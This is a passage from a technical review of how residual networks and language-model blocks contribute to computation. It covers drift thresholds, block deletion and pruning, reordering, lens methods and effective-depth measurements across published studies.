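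The same penalty had little effect on FA. At λ = 10^−4, its hidden state became ten times shorter, but accuracy only went from 37.2% to 37.7%, a change within the variation between seeds. State Bridge, one of the two probe methods, improved much more. Without the penalty, its hidden state grew to a length of about 10^7 and it scored 21.3% in one run. With λ = 10^−2, the length was about 300 and accuracy averaged 45.3%. Reducing drift can therefore greatly improve a method whose signal is good, but a tenfold change in length may make no difference.

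### Checking the thresholds

Hao and colleagues use these observations to define two warning signs, a largest growth ratio above 50 and a gradient shorter than 10^−7 at the final hidden state. The gradient threshold is ten times the minimum that their software uses in the denominator of a cosine. They fail a run on these grounds only if both signs appear, because a long hidden state doesn't make the cosine unreliable when the gradient is still measurable.

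They justify the threshold of 50 by saying that backpropagation, and FA on architectures without normalisation at the end, stay below 10, while DFA exceeds 90 on every architecture. Their detailed results contradict this. The table gives the largest growth ratio in each network.

| Network | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP | 1.0 | 13 | 1,856 |
| ResMLP without final normalisation | 0.8 | 323 | 1,380 |
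| ViT-Mini | 4.1 | 25,000,000 | 760,000 |
| StudentNet | 2.0 | 64 | 6.9 |

FA reaches ratios of 323 and 64 on the two networks without a final normalisation, far above the growth test's limit of 10. DFA on StudentNet has a ratio of 6.9, so it passes the test, although a summary elsewhere in the preprint lists it as failing. The first row averages three seeds, and the other rows use one.

The threshold works well on the standard ResMLP, where any cutoff from 17 to 694 would have given the same results on growth across three seeds. But the threshold doesn't carry over to the other architectures. A cutoff of 5 would separate backpropagation from FA and DFA in all four networks, but it would also flag FA on the standard ResMLP, where training the blocks improved accuracy by 5.2 points. The growth ratio seems better at separating the training rules than at separating useful blocks from useless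 ones.

Because the test takes the maximum over blocks, its result also depends on how the growth is spread across them. A four-block network in which every ratio is 49 would pass, even though its hidden state becomes almost 6 million times longer.

The gradient threshold is meant only to detect an unreliable cosine. On the standard ResMLP, any cutoff from about 4 × 10^−9 to 9 × 10^−7 would have given the same verdicts, but the threshold still needs to be adjusted for how the gradient is calculated. For instance, averaging the loss over a batch divides each example's gradient by the batch size, so a larger batch can push the same network below the threshold. The gradient can also be small simply because the network makes very small errors.

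### The controls a drift measure needs

An untrained copy of the network shows how much the architecture alone makes each block change the signal. In ResMLP, random blocks already have a relative update of about 0.10, so the same value in a trained block is not evidence of learning. The decline of relative updates with depth in pre-LN transformers also begins before training. To attribute a pattern to training, an experimenter has to compare each block's relative update in the trained network with its value at that network's starting weights, measured on the same data.

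A random-label run shows how much of the remaining drift comes from the training rule. The labels should change with every batch, as they did in Hao and colleagues' experiment, because a network could memorise examples with fixed random labels, and its blocks might then do useful work. Hao and colleagues report no such run for backpropagation, so their results don't show how much ordinary training would move the hidden state without a task to learn.

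Neither control shows whether the drift helps. Showing that requires a functional test, such as the depth-utility gap. The test has to use the correct answers, because changes in a network's predictions can mislead in the same way as changes in its hidden state. Kim and Kratsios (2026) prove in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* that a larger shift in a model's output can do less damage than a smaller one, and they apply this result to language models whose blocks store their weights with reduced precision.

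Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.50 and two wrong tokens 0.45 and 0.05. A disturbance in one block swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0.88, but the loss on this token doesn't change. A disturbance in another block lowers the correct token to 0.40 and raises the more likely wrong token to 0.55. The divergence is only 0.02, but the loss rises by 0.22. Ranking the blocks by how much they change the output would put the first block above the second, even though only the second disturbance increases the loss.

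## Removing, skipping and reordering blocks

Deleting a block directly tests whether the network needs it, which the size of the block's update cannot show. Deletion is also simpler to interpret than resetting the block to random weights, because a reset block still adds a random vector to the residual stream. Deleting blocks makes the network faster too, and engineers who shrink language models this way call it layer pruning.

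### What each intervention changes

Skipping block l means setting h_(l+1) = h_l, and deleting a group of n neighbouring blocks means setting h_(l+n) = h_l. To swap blocks l and l+1, the experimenter runs them in the opposite order:

h′ = h_l + f_(l+1)(h_l)

h_(l+2) = h′ + f_l(h′)

Blocks can also run in parallel, in which case they all receive the same hidden state and the experimenter combines their outputs.

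The residual path makes it possible to remove, skip or reorder blocks, because it still carries the earlier blocks' outputs when a block is removed. In a transformer, all hidden states also have the same number of coordinates, so any block can take any of them as input.

Swapping two blocks tests whether their order matters. In the invented four-block network from the first section, block A writes the cat and dog coordinates and block D exchanges them. If D runs before A, it exchanges two empty coordinates, and the readout confuses cats with dogs. Swapping the two wheel detectors, B and C, changes nothing because neither uses the other's output. This swap would be harmless even if the network needed both blocks, so it doesn't show that either can be removed.

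### Deleting blocks from image classifiers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and deleted one block at a time, without retraining. Deleting a block that reduces the size of the image did modest damage, and deleting any other block had no noticeable effect. When they removed any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual path, its accuracy fell to chance.

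They explain the difference by counting paths. With two blocks, the final hidden state is

h_2 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_0 + f_0(h_0))

The signal can pass through both blocks, either one or neither, which makes four paths. A network with n blocks has 2^n paths, and deleting a block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, so removing any layer breaks it. After Veit and colleagues deleted ten of the 54 blocks, 2^44 paths remained and the error was around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. (They put the surviving share of paths at roughly one in a million, but 2^44 / 2^54 is about one in a thousand.)

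The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or shuffled more pairs of them. They conclude that the network behaves like an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined. The path count explains why a residual network can still work after a block is deleted, but not which blocks matter, since deleting any block halves the count. The paths also aren't independent, because f_1 is nonlinear and its output for h_0 + f_0(h_0) is not the sum of its outputs for h_0 and f_0(h_0).

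Later researchers looked for groups of blocks to remove together. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found runs of neighbouring layers with very similar hidden states in large image classifiers, and pruned layers from these runs with little loss of accuracy. Researchers have since used the same principle to prune language models.

### Choosing which blocks to delete from a language model

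*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the single-block test on transformers. The paper reports that only the first block was crucial and that deleting any other block barely raised perplexity. As with resets, deleting blocks one at a time doesn't show how many a network can lose at once.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose several blocks at once to delete. They ran the model on sample text and ranked its blocks by Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a block's input and its output, then deleted the lowest-ranked blocks. They deleted nine of the 32 blocks in the language model Llama2-7B, then put small feed-forward networks in the gaps and retrained. The table gives scores out of 100.

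| Test | Full model | Nine blocks deleted | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 45.39 | 43.96 | 44.47 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 71.26 | 53.02 | 54.83 |
| CHID (choosing a Chinese idiom) | 41.66 | 24.68 | 31.82 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.40 | 0.67 | 4.89 |
| Average of 13 tests | 47.78 | 41.22 | 43.16 |

Deleting more than a quarter of the blocks lowered the model's MMLU score by only 1.4 points, but it almost eliminated the model's ability to summarise. Retraining recovered about 30% of the average loss and 23% of the loss on XSum. The damage was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, whose XSum score fell from 23.45 to 17.59 after Men and colleagues deleted about a quarter of its blocks.

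The MMLU score also barely changed when deleting blocks made a model much worse at predicting text. Deleting nine blocks from a copy of Llama2-7B with lower-precision weights raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, while the MMLU score went from 43.17 to 43.35.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, instead deleted one group of n consecutive blocks. They chose the group with the smallest angular distance between its input and output hidden states. They then "healed" the model by training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

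MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more blocks were deleted, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after deleting 45% to 55% of the blocks in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing moved these points only slightly but had a much larger effect on next-token prediction loss. After healing, the loss stayed close to its original level and rose slowly as more blocks were deleted, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

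A pruned model can do badly on perplexity and well on MMLU, or the reverse. The pruned Llama2-7B had very poor perplexity but normal MMLU scores, while a healed Llama-2-70B with more than half its blocks removed predicted text fairly well but scored at chance on MMLU. Anyone who claims that some blocks are redundant therefore has to say which test the model did well on without them.

### Choosing blocks by how little they change the signal

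Both methods assume that a block is dispensable if it barely changes the direction of the hidden state. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares this way of choosing blocks with three others. Two of them modify the weights and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Replacement copies one block's weights into another block's place, so the first block runs twice and the second not at all. Interchange swaps the two blocks, so both still run. The third, SLEB, uses sample text and reassesses the remaining blocks after each deletion. The table shows how much perplexity rose after Garcia deleted three blocks chosen by each method.

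| Method of choosing | Qwen3-8B (36 blocks) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| SLEB | 11.2% | 28.3% |
| Interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Block Influence | 20.3% | 489.5% |
| One random set | 17.2% | 40.4% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, Block Influence picked blocks 2, 3 and 5, which barely changed the direction of the hidden state but were essential to the model. Replacement did much worse than the random set on Qwen3-8B, and neither swap test did clearly better than random on Llama-3.1-8B. Garcia limited the search behind the 10.2% for interchange to blocks 15 to 21, which are similar to each other. When Garcia spread the deletions out, the figure was 15.3%, close to the random result. But a single random set is a weak control, because another draw could have included an essential block. For example, deleting block 6 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9%, compared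 with 2.5% for block 17.

Damage also accumulates faster than single deletions suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting blocks 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Perplexity is an exponential of the loss, so if the three losses simply added up, the percentages would compound:

1.051 × 1.065 × 1.054 = 1.18

Deleting all three together raised perplexity by 22.3% instead of 18%. Each block was therefore more important when the others were missing.

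### How the test changes the verdict

Benchmarks score language models in two main ways. A likelihood test gives the model a question with several possible answers and marks it correct if it assigns the right answer the highest probability. In a generation test, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. If pruning causes an error that ruins the answer on one token in a thousand, the model completes a 200-token answer without such an error 82% of the time. If the rate is one token in a hundred, this falls to 13%.

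*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deleted one block at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU with both likelihood scoring and generated answers. With likelihood scoring, only the earliest blocks seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, deleting middle and deep blocks also caused substantial drops in accuracy. The questions and the deleted blocks were the same, so the scoring method must account for the difference.

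The verdict also varied with the task. The table gives the largest drops in accuracy after deleting a single block.

| Model and task | Scoring | Largest drop | Blocks responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, looking up stored pairs | Likelihood | 80 points | First few |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | Likelihood | 30 points | Early |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA | Likelihood | 6 points | Early, with smaller losses in the middle |
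| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | Generation | More than 50 points | 6, 23 and 35, among others |

Deleting any block after the first few had almost no effect on the lookup task, but deleting a single deep block could more than halve the number of correct answers on GSM8K. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends on shallow blocks and reasoning on deep ones.

Two of the three blocks they name for GSM8K are weak evidence for that conclusion. Block 6 is the one that raised perplexity by 73.9% in Garcia's experiment, so deleting it seems to damage the model generally. Block 35 is the last block in Qwen3-8B, and a last block may contribute to the readout as much as to any reasoning process. In Llama2-7B, Men and colleagues found that deleting the whole last block raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, while deleting only its feed-forward part raised it to 12.35 and deleting only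 its attention part raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the last feed-forward part works as a piece of the token classifier. Block 23 is better evidence, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. When Llama-3.1-8B answered GSM8K questions, the largest drops, of about 60 points, came from shallow and middle blocks.

Gromov and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reasoning from that of writing many tokens. They pruned Llama-2-70B and tested it on GSM8K, HellaSwag, and a version of MMLU in which the model writes a chain of thought before answering. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell with any amount of pruning, but scores on chain-of-thought MMLU stayed flat over the same range of pruning as scores on ordinary MMLU. They take this as initial evidence that deep blocks matter for reasoning, and that small errors don't necessarily build up over a long answer.

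This comparison is limited because the unpruned model scored only about 43% on MMLU with a chain of thought, compared with about 69% without one, so its written reasoning may have contributed little that pruning could destroy. The results also seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found that the model needed only its early blocks for HellaSwag. But Song and colleagues deleted one block at a time, while Gromov and colleagues deleted groups, and a model may still do well on a task after losing any one block but fail after losing several.

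### Long reasoning

Many current language models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and usually do better when allowed to write more. This is one form of test-time scaling, the use of extra computation when answering. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested whether pruned models still benefit from it. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, budgets of 512 to 8,192 thinking tokens on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They pruned the models in three ways, including removing blocks by Block Influence and removing the deepest blocks first.

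With one block removed, Qwen3-8B still improved as its thinking budget grew. With two or three removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra thinking helped little or not at all. The smaller s1.1-7B was already impaired after losing one block, and after losing two, its accuracy stayed flat or fell as the budget grew. Another form of test-time scaling is to sample many answers and count a problem as solved if any is correct. With up to 32 samples, Qwen3-8B still did much worse on the AIME24 mathematics competition after losing two or more blocks. The same kind of pruning lowered MMLU scores only gradually.

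The pruned models often got stuck in loops. On one AIME24 problem, s1.1-7B with one block missing found the correct prime number, 17, and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. Changing how the model sampled tokens did not fix the looping.

Fine-tuning did not restore the scaling either. The most effective version updated all the weights on 10,000 worked examples. It helped most when two or three blocks were missing, but the model still fell further behind the original as the thinking budget grew. Wang, Lyu and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would work.

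### Changing the order of blocks

Reordering a network's blocks removes none of them, so any damage must come from the order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the middle blocks of Llama2-7B in several ways without retraining. Running them in a random order did less damage than reversing them, and both did less than skipping them, so the blocks do something useful even when they receive hidden states from the wrong depth. One likely reason random order did less damage than reversal is that it keeps about half of all pairs of blocks in their original sequence, while reversal keeps none.

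The most harmful change was replacing all the middle blocks with copies of the central one. The middle blocks therefore do not all compute the same function, because replacing a block with an identical copy would change nothing. Replacing the blocks was also worse than removing them, so repeating the central block's update must have done harm too. Garcia found a similar pattern in swap tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For all 31 neighbouring pairs of blocks, swapping the two changed the predictions less than replacement did, by 70% on average.

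When Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran the middle blocks in parallel and averaged their outputs, the model did better than when those blocks were skipped, but worse than when they were run in reverse order. Feeding the average back through the same blocks several times improved performance, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. They suggest that some blocks contribute only after others have produced output they can use.

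The averaging itself offers another explanation. With M blocks in parallel, the new hidden state is

h + (f_1(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

so the total update is M times smaller than the sum of the blocks' outputs. Repeating the step about M times would bring it back to its usual size. Adding the outputs without dividing by M would show how much of the improvement comes from scale.

Mathematics scores fell most under these changes. When the blocks ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell abruptly. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that block order matters more for step-by-step reasoning than for tasks such as HellaSwag. GSM8K also requires the model to generate an answer, which makes its scores more fragile. But ARC, a multiple-choice science test, also had one of the steepest declines, so generation is probably not the whole explanation.

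### Early, middle and late blocks

Changing the first or last block does far more damage than changing a middle one. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia measured the divergence caused by replacing one block with another, for all 276 pairs. Every pair that included the first or last block had a divergence above 2.0, while the most similar pairs, mostly among blocks 4 to 8, had a divergence of about 0.04. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found a similar division in Llama2-13B, whose hidden states fell into distinct groups for the first block, the next three, the middle blocks and the last one or two.

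In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single blocks and swapped adjacent blocks in eight models. Without fine-tuning, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more blocks were more robust. Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages. The first combines neighbouring tokens into larger units, the second builds up features of the task and the things mentioned in the text, the third turns these into predictions about the next token, and the last removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

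The stages are a hypothesis, but they fit the importance of the last block in Llama2-7B. They also show why it is too broad to call the deeper blocks redundant. Gromov and colleagues found that most of the easily removed blocks were deep, but they recommend never deleting the last one.

### Compensation by later blocks

Deleting a block may be harmless because the block did nothing, because another block duplicates its work, or because a later block changes its behaviour to compensate. In the invented network, the wheel detectors B and C duplicate each other. Suppose instead that C wrote a wheel signal only when the stream did not already contain one. In the intact network, only B would write the signal, but deleting B would still be harmless because C would then write it.

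To distinguish this compensation from duplication, the experimenter has to delete B and check whether C's output changes, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* does for all later blocks. Deleting both blocks would not show which of the two is happening.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports compensation of this kind in real language models. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another changed its output to make up for part of the missing contribution. This also happened in models trained without dropout, where the researchers had expected it less, because dropout disables random parts of the network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

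They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the score of the most likely token. This can hide an earlier block's contribution even if no other block takes over its work. Suppose a block adds 3 to the score of the correct token, and a late layer then subtracts 1 because the score is high. Deleting the block removes the 3, but the late layer also stops subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2. The deletion therefore understates the block's contribution by a third.

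### Unfamiliar inputs

As with resets, a drop in performance after deleting a block doesn't prove that the block did important work. The next block receives an unfamiliar input, h_l instead of h_(l+1), and that alone could cause the drop. Gromov and colleagues expect little damage if the two states are nearly equal. They expect more damage from deletions near the input, because the error then passes through more blocks.

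Experiments by Gromov and colleagues suggest that much of the damage comes from the mismatch. They also tried deleting the deepest blocks except the last, rather than choosing blocks by angular distance. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU quickly fell almost to chance. After healing, the model did about as well as one pruned by angular distance. Healing used at most 328 million tokens, whereas Llama 2 was originally trained on more than 2 trillion. The model probably could not relearn a large body of knowledge from so little text, so the knowledge must have survived in the remaining blocks. They conclude that healing repairs the junction where the blocks are missing.

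Fine-tuning a pruned model may teach the remaining blocks to do some of the deleted blocks' work, so a recovery in performance doesn't prove that the deleted blocks were idle. Fine-tuning can also improve a model in ways unrelated to pruning, such as by making it more familiar with the style of the test. After allowing for this, Garcia found that 200 steps of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B recovered 48% to 60% of the rise in perplexity that pruning had caused.

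A failure to recover is just as ambiguous. The lost test-time scaling may mean that the deleted blocks did something the remaining blocks could not learn, or that 10,000 examples were too few to repair the junction. Replacing a block instead of deleting it can reduce the mismatch from the start by giving later blocks a more familiar input. *The Hydra Effect* substitutes the layer's output on a different prompt, which removes information about the current prompt but keeps the output realistic. The linear replacements of Muhtar and colleagues imitate the block's output on the same input. If a linear replacement works and deletion does not, the network needs the block's output, but a single matrix can supply it.

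## Testing whether later blocks build on earlier results

A late block in a language model can refine a prediction that earlier blocks have formed, for instance by making the leading token more probable. It can also combine earlier results into something that no earlier block had computed. Deleting the block may hurt the model's performance in either case, so researchers need other tests to tell the two apart. The difference matters because combining results requires depth. A question with several dependent steps takes several blocks in sequence, while a few blocks might be enough to refine an existing prediction.

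### One question, two possible solutions

Suppose two 12-block language models complete the sentence "The currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands is the". Both have to get from Fuji to Japan and from Japan to the yen.

In the early model, block 3 finds "Japan", and block 6 uses it to put "yen" ahead of "dollar", the only serious rival. The gap between the two scores is then 1.0, so the softmax function would give "yen" a probability of

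1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) = 73%

Blocks 7 to 12 each add 0.2 to the gap, bringing it to 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. In the late model, information about the country stays on the "Fuji" token until block 8 copies it to the last token, where block 11 turns it into "yen". This model also ends at 90%, so the two outputs look the same.

One way to tell the models apart is to skip a block s and measure how much the output of each later block l changes:

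||f_l(h_l) − f_l(h̄_l)|| / ||f_l(h_l)||

Here h_l is the hidden state that normally reaches block l, and h̄_l is the one that reaches it when block s is skipped. A value near 0 means that block l does nearly the same thing with or without block s.

A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into a prediction. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's own readout to h_l as though the remaining blocks added nothing. It can fail if the middle blocks store information in different directions from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained linear map. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

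tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l h_l + b_l)

where training chooses the matrix A_l and the offset b_l to bring the result close to the model's final prediction.

Residual erasure replaces one token's hidden state after a given block with an average taken over many texts. If the model's answer does not change, the later blocks did not need the information in that token's hidden state. Finally, an experimenter can fit linear maps that predict a deep model's hidden states from a shallow model's. The table gives the result of each test on the two imaginary models.

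| Test | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Skip block 8 | "Yen" falls from 90% to 88%, and the outputs of blocks 9 to 12 stay the same | Block 11 receives no country, so its output changes and the model loses "yen" |
| Apply a lens after block 6 | "Yen" leads with 73% | No clear answer |
| Erase the "Fuji" token after block 6 | No effect | The model loses "yen" |
| Fit linear maps from a six-block model | If the small model finds "yen" in its block 3, that block matches block 6 | If the small model can't answer, none of its blocks predicts what block 11 adds |

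### A change halfway through the network

Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts ran tests of this kind on Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They found that blocks in the second half of the network, apart from the last few, changed the residual stream much less than blocks in the first half, with a sharp drop near the middle. The stream grows steadily in pre-LN models, but that would shrink the relative updates gradually, so it probably does not explain the sudden drop.

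Csordás and colleagues used a skip test to look for information passing between tokens. They skipped a block only for the tokens up to a chosen position, then measured changes only at later tokens, where any effect must have travelled through attention. On GSM8K problems, skipping a block in the second half had little effect on the later blocks' outputs or on the predictions for later tokens. They recorded the largest change over all their prompts and positions, so a single strong dependence would have shown up, whereas an average could have hidden it.

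When Csordás and colleagues skipped blocks at every position in Llama 3.1 70B, the blocks in the second half still had large effects on the model's prediction of the next token. They conclude that these blocks adjust the probabilities for that token mostly independently of one another.

However, measuring only later tokens can miss a block that combines earlier results. Block 11 of the late model does this at the last token, and if the answer is one word long, no later token shows the effect. The current prediction would change, but a block that only refines can change that prediction too.

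The halfway change is common, but the Qwen 3 models show it less clearly. Their later blocks' updates stayed steadier than those of the Llama models. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the early blocks mattered less than the late ones and seemed to collect information without building on each other's results. The model began to combine information across tokens only around block 40, and most of this happened in a single block.

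Protein models, like language models, divide work unevenly among their blocks. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied layer skipping and early readouts to 26 protein models from seven families. A subset of the blocks often did much of the useful computation, while the rest mainly made small refinements.

### Questions with more steps

If a model solves a question one step at a time, adding steps should push some of the work into later blocks. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

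d = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the effect of skipping block l on later computation or predictions. The score is the average block number, weighted by effect. They computed it for MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions chain together a known number of facts. With 20 random examples at each level, the score didn't rise with difficulty on either dataset. Erasing single tokens gave a similar result. On an arithmetic question, Llama 3.1 70B did not use more depth for the later steps of the calculation than for the earlier ones.

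The depth score is an average, though, so it can stay the same even when a question uses more blocks. Suppose a two-step question depends equally on blocks 10 and 20, while a four-step question depends equally on blocks 5, 10, 20 and 25. The four-step question uses twice as many blocks, but the depth score is 15 for both. A flat score is therefore evidence that the work doesn't shift to later blocks, but not that harder questions use no more blocks.

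In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues report experiments suggesting that something like this happens. They gave models short stories, each stating a chain of two to ten family relations and ending with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the model had to complete with one token.

To trace the information, they changed one relation in a story, for example from brother to father, and ran the model on both versions. Then they copied the hidden state of one token, at one depth, from the original run into the changed run. If a and b are the two leads of the original answer over the new one in the original and changed runs, and c is its lead after copying, the recovery score is

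(c − b) / (a − b)

with negative values set to zero. A score of 1 means that this hidden state carried everything needed to restore the original answer. By repeating this for different tokens and depths, Curth and colleagues could follow a relation on its way to the last token.

With longer chains, the models generally started moving and combining the information at an earlier block. This uses more of the network, but would leave the depth score unchanged or lower it. The logit lens gave weaker evidence. In the largest models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers to short chains began to appear several blocks before correct answers to long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference, but they did badly on the task, so there may have been little successful reasoning to locate.

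Curth and colleagues found clearer evidence after training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task itself. The effect was strongest when this training was not designed to preserve the models' general language ability. Csordás and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. In individual examples, the apparent increase in the late blocks' importance was limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

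Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for deeper calculations. They used still more of their blocks when trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting unpredictable text takes up capacity the model could otherwise use for calculation. They checked only four examples by hand, so these results are tentative. But the results do indicate that the transformer architecture can use depth this way, and that ordinary pretraining may discourage it.

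The choice of tokens may also explain some of the disagreement. Csordás and colleagues averaged over positions in the answer, whereas Curth and colleagues looked only at the token that completed the reasoning. Gupta and colleagues found that models settle on different tokens at very different depths. When a correct answer such as "New York City" has several tokens, models need the most blocks to settle on the first and far fewer for the others. They also tend to settle on function words and punctuation in earlier blocks than nouns and verbs. If one token in ten requires extra reasoning and is settled ten blocks later, the average for the whole answer moves by only one block.

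### What a lens can show

A lens can make an early prediction look more definite than it is. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that, after the first block, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed before the last block. They describe the early blocks as making statistical guesses, which later blocks correct once they have more context.

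Another possible explanation is how the lens is trained. When a hidden state contains little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final predictions does best by predicting common tokens, so it could produce a guess that the model never uses. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and report that their results reflect information in the early blocks, but this possibility is still a reason to check any lens against an intervention.

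Gupta and colleagues checked a lens reading of multiple-choice questions by copying hidden states between prompts. According to the lens, the valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the network, and the model chose among them in the second half. The researchers copied a hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers were "positive" and "negative", into an MMLU question. When they copied it at an early block, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they copied it after a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. This change occurred at about the depth the lens had indicated.

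This result also shows how broad the word "refinement" can be. Choosing between A and C decides whether the answer is right, even if both letters already ranked near the top. In the early model, however, blocks 7 to 12 never change the leading token. A test that measures only how closely an intermediate prediction resembles the final one may not distinguish these two cases.

The logit lens can also miss information that is present in a form the readout can't use. Curth and colleagues used it to read family relations from about two-thirds of the way through most networks, though the depth varied between model families and was greatest in Qwen2.5 models. They chose the logit lens because they wanted to know when a hidden state was ready for the readout, which can be later than when the model has computed the answer.

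### The same computation spread over more blocks

A deeper model might use its extra blocks for computations that a shallower one cannot perform. Csordás and colleagues looked for these by comparing two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from every depth of the small model to every depth of the large one. The models have 28 and 48 blocks, so this took 1,344 maps. The error of each map was

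||large state − predicted state|| / ||large state||

The best matches between blocks of the small and large models were at equal relative depth. Block 14, halfway through the small model, corresponded roughly to block 24 of the large one. The large model looked like a stretched version of the small one, using about 1.7 blocks for what the small model did in one. If it had performed the small model's computation first and then done something new, its early blocks should have matched small-model blocks with about the same number, and its last 20 or so should have matched nothing well.

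Together with the weak links between late blocks, this supports the conclusion that deeper models spread similar computation over more blocks. But the maps can't rule out new computation that occupies a small part of the hidden state. Suppose the large model's state has length 100 and includes a new feature of length 5, at a right angle to everything else. A map that predicts everything except that feature has an error of only 5%. The best match could stay on the diagonal even if the new feature determines the model's answer.

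Some of the diagonal pattern may also arise because all language models start with the current token and end with a prediction of the next one. States near the two ends should therefore match across models, regardless of what happens in between. A useful control would fit maps between two models of the same size trained from different random starts, to measure how much error to expect when depth is the same. Csordás and colleagues studied only one pair of models, because fitting the maps took 80 days of GPU time, and they say others should check the result on deeper models.

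Spreading the computation over more blocks may still be useful. In a regression on 132 base models from a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher even after controlling for width. Smaller steps may help a model match the probabilities in real text more closely. The regression can't rule out other explanations, such as deeper models having better training data.

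### Effective depth by size, training and task

Csordás and colleagues judged most of their tests from plots. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned three of the measurements into effective-depth scores:

- The cosine score is the block at which the average cosine between the outputs and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing features and a positive one as strengthening them.
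- The divergence score is the block at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum.
- The overlap score is the block at which the five leading tokens under the logit lens first have an average overlap of more than 0.3 with the final five.

The table shows each score divided by the number of blocks for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models. One was added to each score before dividing because the numbering starts at zero.

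| Parameters | Blocks | Cosine, HellaSwag | Cosine, GSM8K | Cosine, AIME24 | Divergence, GSM8K | Overlap, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On GSM8K, the effective depth measured by cosine rises from 21 blocks in the smallest model to 47 in the largest, but its ratio to total depth hardly changes. The larger models therefore have more effective blocks and more ineffective ones. The lens ratios rise slightly with model size.

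HellaSwag is the easiest of the three tasks and AIME24 the hardest. By the cosine score, all four models used more depth on GSM8K than on either of the other two. Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more depth for harder problems. The scores still vary between tasks, by as much as four blocks out of 28.

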